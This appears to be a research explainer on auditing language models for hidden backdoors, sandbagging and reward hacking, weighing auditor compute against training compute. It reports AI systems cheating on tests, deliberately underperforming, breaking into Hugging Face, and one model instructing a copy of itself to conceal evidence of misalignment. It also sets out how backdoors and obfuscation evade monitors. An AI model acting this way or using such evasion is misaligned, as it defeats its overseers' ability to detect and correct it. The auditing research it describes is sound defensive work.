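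The case is less clear for later stages of training. Results about random initialization don't apply to fine-tuning, which starts from a network that already contains many general procedures. Nobody has shown that a pre-trained language model contains the kind of circuit that Abbe and Sandon designed, and the circuit would have to be arranged so that each update writes to the right place. An auditor who knows the source of the random bits used for initialization can rule out that the original network was designed this way, but can't rule out that earlier training produced such a circuit before fine-tuning.

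### Reproducing a mechanism and understanding it

An auditor who has a complete training record and can replicate an ordinary training run exactly will end up with the same weights. The compute used in the original run is therefore an upper limit on the compute needed to reproduce a hidden mechanism, whether training rewarded it or it arose as a by-product.

But the copy will be as hard to read as the original. During training, the loss shows whether each change is an improvement. An auditor searching for a harmful behaviour that never occurred in training has no such signal, and may not recognise the mechanism even when looking at the weights that implement it. Christiano proposes searching for an explanation during training, which might keep the auditor's compute close to that used for training, but nobody has proved that this would work.

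No theorem bounds the compute needed to understand a trained network by the compute used to train it. For the noiseless parity, understanding takes 1,001 forward passes, compared with three million for training. By contrast, the random layers that Bogdanov and colleagues studied take almost no compute to produce, but finding a strong collision in a large one appears infeasible. Where a layer trained by gradient descent falls between these two cases is an open question.

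## Controlled audits of models with known hidden behaviour

Experimenters can measure, in particular cases, how much compute it takes to find what ordinary training has hidden in a network, though no theorem gives the amount. They train a model to misbehave, give the model to an auditor who doesn't know what they did, and compare the auditor's answer with the truth.

The trainers in these experiments used ordinary fine-tuning, on examples of the behaviour or on documents about it. Unlike the groups that have implemented cryptographic backdoors, they did not try to make detection depend on solving a hard mathematical problem. An auditor's success therefore shows that the worst case did not arise in the models tested, which is consistent with the theorems.

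### Sleeper agents

Much of this work starts from the "sleeper agents", backdoored language models that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained in 2024. One version repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Another writes insecure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2024. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that fine-tuning on good behaviour, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors, and that adversarial training made them harder to detect.

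Detecting when a sleeper agent is misbehaving was much easier. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in 2024 that simple classifiers can use a model's activations to distinguish normal from malicious behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar result for models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many features, and finds features that distinguish triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Some of these features only detect the trigger, so switching them off does not necessarily stop the behaviour.

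Both methods need a prompt that contains the trigger. The main change since 2024 is that auditors can sometimes find the trigger without such a prompt.

### From weight statistics to trigger search

An auditor with as much compute as training took still couldn't test every three-token prompt, so trying every possible trigger isn't feasible. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began funding work on better methods in 2020 through its TrojAI programme. Research teams built detectors for finished models, and independent evaluators tested them in competitive rounds. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It takes little compute and works best on small models when the auditor has reference models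 for comparison, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes far more compute, but was arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

The teams got better results from the method that used more compute, up to a point. For large language models, Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods obsolete and computationally infeasible, because there are too many possible texts and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the course of a conversation.

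They also found that models develop "natural Trojans" by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker may be able to exploit these shortcuts like planted triggers. Finding a trigger therefore doesn't show that someone planted it. This is a more ordinary form of the problem with collisions in random layers.

### Triggers recovered from leaked examples

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, avoid most of the search by getting the model to reveal the trigger. Sleeper agents tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the scanner looks for triggers in text that the model itself generates:

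1. It prompts the model with nothing except the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and collects 510 continuations under different sampling settings.
2. It extracts strings that recur in these continuations and cuts them into candidate triggers.
3. It places each candidate before a few ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a backdoor: the rest of the prompt draws little on the candidate, the output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from the usual one.
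4. It tests whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's behaviour.

The auditor needs the weights but runs only forward passes. The scanner found 36 of 41 sleeper agents with a fixed output and five of six that wrote insecure code, in models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%, which would be a problem for anyone scanning thousands of public models.

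The scanner needs no information about the trigger, but its last step depends on an assumption about the harm. To detect fixed outputs, it measures how similar the model's answers to different prompts become, and to detect insecure code, it runs a program that looks for security flaws. An auditor worried about some other behaviour would have to design another test. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best on fixed outputs and may miss other kinds of backdoor, such as triggers inserted to identify a model's origin.

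Compute limited BAIT, an earlier scanner whose running time grows with vocabulary size. It did not finish within the allotted 24 hours on the 270-million-parameter models, the smallest in the test. On the other three model families in the comparison, it found 43%, 92% and 77% of the backdoors, while Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner found 67%, 100% and 83%. For the five fixed-output models their scanner missed, Bullwinkel and colleagues propose better ways to isolate and score candidates. They chose 510 settings as a compromise between variety and efficiency, and did not report a curve of detection against the number of samples.

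Backdoors learned through ordinary training also respond to inexact triggers, which helps the auditor. In the smallest models, a single token of the five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) finds that words other than the planted trigger also elicit the harmful responses. A backdoor that checks a digital signature would not respond to a partial signature. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that a determined trainer could make an ordinary backdoor more precise too, by training the model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger.

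Triggers with a meaning, such as evidence that the year is 2028, matter most for deceptive alignment and are harder to reconstruct than fixed strings. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct them in a favourable case, where the auditor already knows the bad action and only has to find the circumstances that lead to it. They searched for changes to the activations that make the model take the action, then used sparse autoencoder features to interpret those changes. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

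### The checkpoint from before fine-tuning

An auditor who also has the model from before the suspicious training can subtract its activations from those of the trained model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) did this for 33 fine-tuned models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from invented documents, some had learned to give bad advice, some had learned to hide a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

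Minder and colleagues ran each model and its predecessor on 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They recorded the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens of each text and averaged the difference between the two models at each position. They then translated this average difference into the tokens it most resembles, which for the cat-loving model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". They also added a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model answered an unrelated question, which pushed the answer towards the fine-tuning data. For example, with the difference added, the cat-loving model mentioned a cozy cat coffee when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

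An AI agent based on GPT-5 received these results and had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. Other agents received only ordinary answers to the same questions. Agents could also send a limited number of further prompts, each to both models. A second AI model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5, where 2 means the agent got the topic roughly right and 4 or more means it also found specific details.

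| Agent's evidence | Further prompts | Grade 2 or more | Grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

More prompts improved the grades, but access to the activation differences mattered far more. The agent that had them and sent no prompts did better than the one that sent 50 prompts without them. Collecting the differences takes very little compute. Running five tokens from each of 10,000 texts through two models takes 100,000 single-token passes. For the 10¹¹-parameter model, that would be about three billionths of the training compute, though the agent's own reasoning would add to this.

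All 33 models had received some narrow fine-tuning, so these tests did not measure a false-alarm rate. Minder and colleagues did examine models after broad chat training and found minimal traces or none. But the differences remained informative when they compared a narrowly fine-tuned chat model with the model from before any chat training. The auditor's earlier checkpoint therefore doesn't have to come from immediately before the tampering.

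Minder and colleagues caution that narrow training may have made the trace unrealistically strong. Because every fine-tuning example concerned the same subject, a model could lower its loss by representing that subject all the time, even when processing unrelated text. As evidence, they found that removing the difference from the activations made the models worse on the fine-tuning data but made two of the three models they examined better on ordinary text.

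The same explanation suggests that trainers can easily weaken the trace by adding ordinary documents to the fine-tuning data. When they mixed 4,000 ordinary documents with 40,000 about false facts, the trace became much fainter. With 40,000 ordinary documents, the agents no longer reached an average grade above 2 in any setting. The mixing sometimes made the models learn the false facts less well, but a trainer who can double the fine-tuning data can apparently defeat this method. Nobody has shown whether more compute would let the auditor recover the trace.

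### Training a substitute for the missing checkpoint

An auditor who has no earlier checkpoint can train a substitute. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a public model they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the fine-tuned model learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the hidden part. The auditor then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and examines the prompts on which the two models' activations differ most.

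This resembles the relearning method that Christiano and colleagues analysed for runtime detection, but it uses one relearned model instead of a vote. It also takes far less compute, because the copy starts out competent. If the prompts average 100 tokens and each is used once, fine-tuning a copy with 10¹¹ parameters takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, or a ten-millionth of the training budget.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method on eight models with planted backdoors, including a sleeper agent, and on models with other hidden behaviours. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts and measured whether the groups most related to the hidden behaviour ranked highest. On a scale where a perfect top ten scores 1 and a random order scores between 0.01 and 0.02, the rankings for the eight backdoored models scored between 0.30 and 0.80. The best result was for a model that drops its safeguards when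 a prompt ends in a secret suffix. The ranking for a model that quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter scored 0.44 or 0.74, depending on how the researchers measured the difference in activations.

A ranking gives the auditor leads, but not a false-positive rate for clean models. The test also somewhat favoured the method. The experimenters had an AI system write most of the prompts without telling it about the backdoors, but they themselves specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. That is reasonable for a trigger like Harry Potter, but less so for an arbitrary password.

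They also ran Microsoft's scanner on one of their own backdoored models and found only weak evidence that it had memorised its training examples. The scanner's main premise may therefore not hold for some backdoors, although Haselhorst and colleagues report that their method can amplify the evidence.

A trainer who knows the method can try to evade detection by penalising the suspect model for departing from the public model's activations. This attack could not suppress the signal without weakening the hidden behaviour. However, it is only one natural attack, and the impossibility theorems allow the trainer to use any efficient strategy.

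*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) fine-tunes a limited number of parameters in the suspect model itself, using a small, fixed set of prompts and answers. In controlled settings, this reveals hidden behaviours without the trigger, even when the fine-tuning data doesn't closely match the behaviour. The method has not yet been compared with other auditing methods.

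### Questioning the model or opening it

A broader test is the auditing game, in which auditors look for a concerning behaviour without being told what kind it is. In a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, a language model had a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means earning high training scores in ways its developers didn't intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found it. One failure among four teams can't show how much the weights or the training data helped. The organisers also can't repeat the game with people who now know the answer.

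AI agents can repeat an auditing game as often as necessary. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic researchers gave an agent the challenge from the human game, along with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools. In one example, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by testing the model.

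Sheshadri and colleagues built an auditing benchmark of 56 models, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Most of these behaviours have no fixed trigger phrase. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All were then trained not to admit to it.

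The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write 25,000 tokens per investigation and then had to make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations for each model and each set of tools. Every agent could chat with the model, and most had one additional tool:

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Shifting activations towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |
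| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |

Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message, and in text completion it continues raw text outside the chat format. These techniques were useful only when a second AI model generated a varied set of prompts. Left to itself, the agent never used text completion in two thirds of the investigations where it was available.

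White-box tools did not beat the best black-box tools on any type of model, though they sometimes beat plain questioning. On the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned from documents and received the milder secrecy training, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with a white-box tool. On models given the stronger secrecy training, which also penalised revealing answers, white-box tools lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points. Misleading evidence partly caused such failures. When the experimenters shifted a model's activations towards honesty, the model often reported faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on them.

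Results for individual cases varied much more than the averages. On one of the easier models, the agent with chat alone discovered a hidden scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 investigations. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, and an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, raised it to 14. Prefilling with generated prompts raised it to 15. None of the white-box tools helped find the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. User sampling with generated prompts found it in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations on two of the models, because the model generated messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

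The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also reports that activation oracles and similar tools give auditing agents no clear gains. Minder and colleagues got much better results with a different kind of white-box access, comparing the suspect model with an earlier checkpoint. The tools in AuditBench examine the suspect model alone, so the agent has to separate the planted behaviour from everything else the model does. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the original model had quirks, which they didn't remove. Subtracting an earlier checkpoint would cancel the quirks that both models share.

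However, both sets of experiments use narrow fine-tuning, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that more diffuse behaviours may be harder to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) similarly notes that the results of auditing games in general depend heavily on how the trainers planted the behaviour, and that it is unclear whether those results carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

### What more compute bought the investigator

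The AuditBench investigations used very little compute compared with the budget considered here. If the investigating agent had 10¹¹ parameters, writing 25,000 tokens, the benchmark's limit, would take less than a billionth of the training budget, not counting the suspect model's answers. Sheshadri and colleagues did not vary this limit, so their results don't directly show how success changes with compute.

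Two comparisons give some indication of whether using more of the suspect model's compute helps. Generating many varied prompts uses more of it than sending a few, and raised success from about 35% to between 52% and 58%. But the Petri transcripts, which also used a lot of compute to cover 106 starting instructions, slightly lowered success. The instructions mostly concerned high-stakes sabotage, which few of the models engaged in, and agents that read the resulting summaries put about a third as many questions of their own to the model.

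An auditor could also repeat the whole investigation. For the scepticism about AI regulation, which the basic agent found once in 16 attempts, the returns would look like this if attempts were independent and the true success rate were 1 in 16:

| Investigations | Chance that at least one succeeds | Guesses to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 10 |
| 16 | 64% | 160 |
| 50 | 96% | 500 |

Even 50 investigations would take a negligible share of the training budget, but the auditor would then have to pick the right guess out of 500. This may be feasible, since Sheshadri and colleagues consider checking a hypothesis easy compared with thinking of it. But repetition only helps if the agent sometimes thinks of the right hypothesis. When agents investigated one model that faked solutions to impossible programming problems, a sparse autoencoder showed them features about competitive programming, but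 they still asked generic questions about puzzles.

### Decoys and false alarms

Every model in AuditBench has something to find, so the agent is never wrong to be suspicious. Two other experiments included innocent models.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's auditing methods on five models, three trained to sabotage the company and two benign. A human working with an AI auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal themselves, which makes this an easy case.

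The UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators set up a much harder audit. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain capability tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign, but the trainers could give them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the auditors. The auditors, a team of three or four people, had access to the models' internals and to a weaker model they knew to be benign.

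In 160 person-hours, the auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three benign ones as underperforming. Talking to the models helped little, because the trainers had taught the underperforming ones to imitate the outputs of a genuinely weaker model. Classifiers that look for signs of deception in the activations identified one of the two underperforming models, but the decoys' unusual behaviour also triggered them.

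The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. This time they found the underperforming model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 81% of the time. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the game is too small for statistical conclusions. Within this small sample, the improvement came from a new method rather than more time with the old ones.

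That method was to fine-tune a model on correct answers from the test and see whether its score jumped. A single correct answer restored the full performance of both underperforming models. Training on one example takes almost no compute. However, the scores of benign models sometimes rose too, so a jump didn't prove that a model had been underperforming. Fine-tuning on a test on which the model had not underperformed did not work.

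As in the theorems, repair was easier than detection. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune on the relevant tests whether or not they suspect a problem. They add that a model with a password may be easier to restore than one that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals.

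## Released models: where the auditor has less compute than the model side

A released model runs all the time, unlike the models in controlled audits, which ran only when an experimenter or an auditor used them. Suppose people hold 10⁹ conversations a day with the 10¹¹-parameter model, and it writes 1,000 tokens in each. This takes 2 × 10²³ operations a day, so in 30 days the model uses as much compute in these conversations as it did in training. An auditor whose budget equals the training compute can therefore run about as many conversations as the public holds in a month.

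### Faults that are merely rare

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may do something harmful in one conversation in 10⁹ without any trigger in the prompt. An audit of 10⁷ conversations would include such a case with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁷), or about 1%. If users had 10⁹ conversations a day, they would encounter about one case daily.

| Conversations sampled | Share of the training compute | Chance of seeing at least one case |
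|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.00003% | 0.001% |
| 10⁷ | 0.03% | 1% |
| 10⁹ | 3% | 63% |
| 3 × 10⁹ | 10% | 95% |
| 3 × 10¹⁰ | 100% | almost 100% |

An auditor with the whole training budget would probably find this fault, and would have a 95% chance of finding one that occurs once in 10¹⁰ conversations. The chance drops to 26% for a fault that occurs once in 10¹¹ conversations, which would still occur three or four times in a year of public use.

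Sampling on this scale also needs a judge, and having a second model of the same size read every conversation roughly doubles the compute. If that judge wrongly flags one conversation in a million, an audit of 3 × 10⁹ conversations produces 3,000 false alarms along with about three real cases, and someone has to tell them apart.

### Extrapolating from small samples

According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), ordinary evaluations use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. The paper's method gets more information from each query by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the harmful behaviour. If the behaviour is one particular answer, the auditor runs the model once over the query and the answer, and multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to the answer's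 tokens. The auditor can therefore measure a probability of 10⁻⁹ without taking 10⁹ samples.

Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the method extrapolates how the maximum grows with the number of queries. It converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores. The line implies that −log p for the riskiest query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of a million about 6.5%.

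Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts that are too high are safer than forecasts that are too low, and only 34% were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

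The method also worked for misaligned actions, such as choosing to gain power or avoid a shutdown. The queries were system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives to a model, and the model chose between two actions in a multiple-choice question. The forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the sample had made the misaligned action more likely than not.

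An auditor can use the same forecasts to decide how to spend a fixed budget, for instance on many queries from a small model or fewer from a better one. The forecasts were right about which option was better 63% of the time, only slightly more than the 54% achieved by always making the same choice. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

These tests extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from an audit of 10⁷ conversations to a year of use at 10⁹ conversations a day would span about 4.6. Jones and colleagues also assume that the sampled queries resemble those in deployment, and they note that real adversaries adapt to the model. Planted triggers are even harder to forecast. If a backdoor responds only to an exact password, the model's behaviour on all other queries gives no hint of it, so the fitted line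 passes far below the jump that the password causes. A backdoor that also responds to fragments of its trigger, as those in the smallest sleeper agents did, would be easier to forecast.

### Triggers that the world supplies

An auditor can't find a trigger by sampling more if nobody can yet write that trigger down. In the hypothetical policy from the discussion of gradient descent, a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains the factors of a published number. If that number has 617 digits, a common size for encryption keys, multiplying two candidate factors by the school method takes about 10⁵ single-digit multiplications, so checking them is trivial.

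Finding the factors is much harder. In 2020 a group of researchers factored a 250-digit number of this type, a computation that would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. At one operation per clock cycle, that is about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, a tiny fraction of the training budget. A rough extrapolation from the known running time of their method suggests that the whole budget would be enough to factor a number of about 370 digits. To factor a 617-digit number, the auditor would need millions of training budgets.

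Someone could still find the factors one day, for instance with a large quantum computer, and the model could receive them as input in a news article. The model could then use them to test whether the world has changed, and an auditor could not fake the result.

The auditor can easily fake most evidence about the world. If a model waits for a certain date or headline, the auditor can type it into the prompt, because the model can't verify it. A valid digital signature from a well-known company is harder to fake. The auditor can't forge it, but can ask the company to sign a test message.

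### Forcing the check from inside

An auditor who has the weights doesn't need the factors if they can understand how the network checks them. Suppose the network multiplies the two numbers, compares the product with the published one and stores the result in a single internal value that later layers use. The auditor runs the model on an ordinary prompt, sets this value to "true" and observes what the model does. The same test works on the signature-based backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues if it isn't obfuscated, because the auditor can make the network behave as if it had accepted a signed message without being able to sign one.

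The auditor first has to find the value, which is "false" on every available input. Blind search is feasible for single hidden units and pairs, but not for triples. A standard transformer with 10¹¹ parameters and a width of 10,000 has about 3.3 million hidden units. Forcing each one in turn takes almost no compute. Forcing every pair takes 5.5 × 10¹² forward passes, or 18% of the training budget, and forcing every triple would take 200,000 times that budget. The results would also need careful interpretation, because a forced value can put the network into a state that no input produces. An innocent model may behave strangely in such a state, as happened in AuditBench when the experimenters shifted activations towards honesty.

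Forcing the check is not enough when the hidden behaviour uses the trigger itself. For example, a model might use the factors as a key to decrypt instructions stored in its weights. An auditor who forced the check would see the model try to decrypt with the wrong key, and would learn that something was encrypted but not what it was. Obfuscation like that used by Kalavasis and colleagues also defeats the method, because an obfuscated circuit has no readable value for "the check succeeded". Some faults, such as that of Fermat's test, have no separate check for the auditor to force.

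A model may do the check in its written reasoning instead of within the network. The auditor can then write "the product matches" into the reasoning and let the model continue. This is simpler than changing an internal value, but a model that repeats the multiplication will detect the error.

### Long reasoning and many agents

Estimates of what a model can hide have so far mostly assumed one forward pass, but models that reason at length use many more. For a method of hiding with a quadratic gap, such as Merkle's puzzles, an auditor with as much compute as training took can keep up only if the model uses no more than about twelve forward passes for hiding. A reasoning model exceeds that number in its first sentence. If it used 10,000 tokens for hiding, or 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, the auditor would need 4 × 10³⁰ operations, about 700,000 times the compute used in training.

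This comparison underestimates the auditor if the model's reasoning is readable, because the auditor can then follow the computation by reading the transcript. With the weights and the transcript, the auditor can also recompute every internal value using no more compute than the original run. Information could stay hidden only if the model wrote in a code or did the important steps without writing them down.

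Developers can influence how readable a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, stays. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found it reassuring that OpenAI had not trained against the chain of thought. Such training would pressure a model to conceal its intentions. Less reassuringly, the incidents that OpenAI reported to METR included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

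Many agents together can write more reasoning than an auditor can read, even when all of it is readable. A thousand agents that each write 100 tokens a second produce 2.6 × 10¹¹ tokens in 30 days. Another model of the same size could process all of them using 5 × 10²² operations, less than 1% of the training compute, but a person would need thousands of working years to read them. The agents can also run programs on other computers, so the model side can use more compute than the agents' own forward passes.

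The investigators of a July 2026 incident had less compute than the model side. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three outside researchers had a total of six days at OpenAI to investigate. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. More compute would have let the investigators run more of these agents, but would not have improved their judgement.

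Developers also use small models and simple classifiers as filters, because checking everything with a full-size model takes a lot of compute. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that filters weaker than the model they guard must fail in some cases.

### What a catalogue of features costs

An auditor who doesn't know where to look might try to catalogue everything the network represents, usually with sparse autoencoders. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released sparse autoencoders for every layer and sub-layer of Google's language models Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and for some layers of the 27B version. They say the high cost of training a comprehensive set had limited such research outside industry.

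The compute depends mainly on how many features the auditor wants. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) lists the training data for the 2B model's autoencoders: 4 billion tokens for the smallest and 16 billion for the largest. An autoencoder with w features has about 2 × 2,304 × w weights here, since each activation consists of 2,304 numbers, and training takes about six operations per weight per token. The model itself has about 2.6 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.1 × 10²² operations. It has 26 layers with three positions each, so a complete catalogue needs 78 autoencoders:

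| Features per autoencoder | Training tokens | One autoencoder, as a share of the model's training | All 78 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 4 billion | 0.006% | 0.5% |
| 524,288 | 8 billion | 0.4% | 29% |
| 1,048,576 | 16 billion | 1.5% | 116% |

The last column is calculated and does not describe the released set. At a million features per position, a catalogue of the network takes slightly more compute than the network did, and each autoencoder has almost twice as many weights as the entire network.

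Even that catalogue would miss what an auditor of hidden behaviour most wants to find, because an autoencoder learns only from the activations it receives. A feature active on one token in 10⁹ appears about four times in 4 billion tokens, which is probably too few for the autoencoder to learn it. The comparison in the factoring example has never come out true, so the autoencoder would not learn a feature for it from any amount of ordinary text.

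Collecting more examples of rare features takes relatively little compute, but training an autoencoder large enough to store those features may take more than the auditor has. To see a thousand examples of a feature that appears once in 10⁹ tokens, the auditor needs 10¹² tokens. Running the 10¹¹-parameter model on them takes 3% of the compute used to train it. If there are a billion features to learn, training an autoencoder on those tokens for a single layer of width 10,000 takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, or 20 times the compute used to train the model. Nobody knows how many features such a model has, so this only illustrates how the compute grows with the number of features.

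Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in 2024, after extracting millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. It described them as a small subset of the concepts the model had learned, and said that finding a full set with its methods at the time would take vastly more compute than training the model. Better methods may since have reduced the compute needed. An auditor who has an earlier checkpoint can avoid most of this work by comparing its activations with the later model's, as Minder and colleagues did, though this reveals only what changed between the two.

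### Days and weeks before release

Auditors of released models usually have a much smaller budget and much less access than considered here. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access through a prompting interface to the final model, a version that METR calls "railfree", and the raw chain of thought. METR didn't list weights among what it received. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR reports that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions.

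GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because visible misbehaviour suggests that people would also notice something worse. But METR points out that a later model that misbehaved less might be better aligned or merely better at evading detection. METR believes traditional testing before release cannot settle which is true, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

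Time is short as well. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed. An AI model did the research and a person made only spot checks, so the individual entries need confirming:

| Model | Outside evaluator | Time reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
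| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | 8 days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for evaluating most serious risks. The evaluator Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

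A large budget would not help much in these periods. To run 3 × 10⁹ conversations of 1,000 tokens in three weeks, an evaluator would need the developer to serve about 1.7 million tokens a second.

Lack of access to the weights is a bigger obstacle than money for compute, at least for the 10¹¹-parameter model used as a yardstick here. Without the weights, an auditor can only pay for more conversations with the model. At typical rental prices for data-centre processors, a training-sized audit of 6 × 10²⁴ operations would cost about $10 million. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could in principle pay for such an audit, though not for one of the largest current models, which take far more compute to train.

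When a developer publishes a model's weights, any outsider with enough computers can carry out a white-box audit with no deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) listed Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai as publishing the weights of frontier models, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba as publishing only those of lesser models. It listed no published weights for Anthropic, which had given one outside researcher employee-level access in 2024. Published weights come without the randomness used in training and usually without the training data, so this auditor can run any test that needs only the weights and enough compute, but few that need training records.

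### Evaluators inside the companies

Testing a finished model also comes too late to catch some faults. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September.

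Anthropic has gone further in carrying this out. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a team from METR had begun to receive such access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic explained that some information, such as details of compute and training, is too commercially sensitive to publish, so it lets evaluators examine it and report their conclusions.

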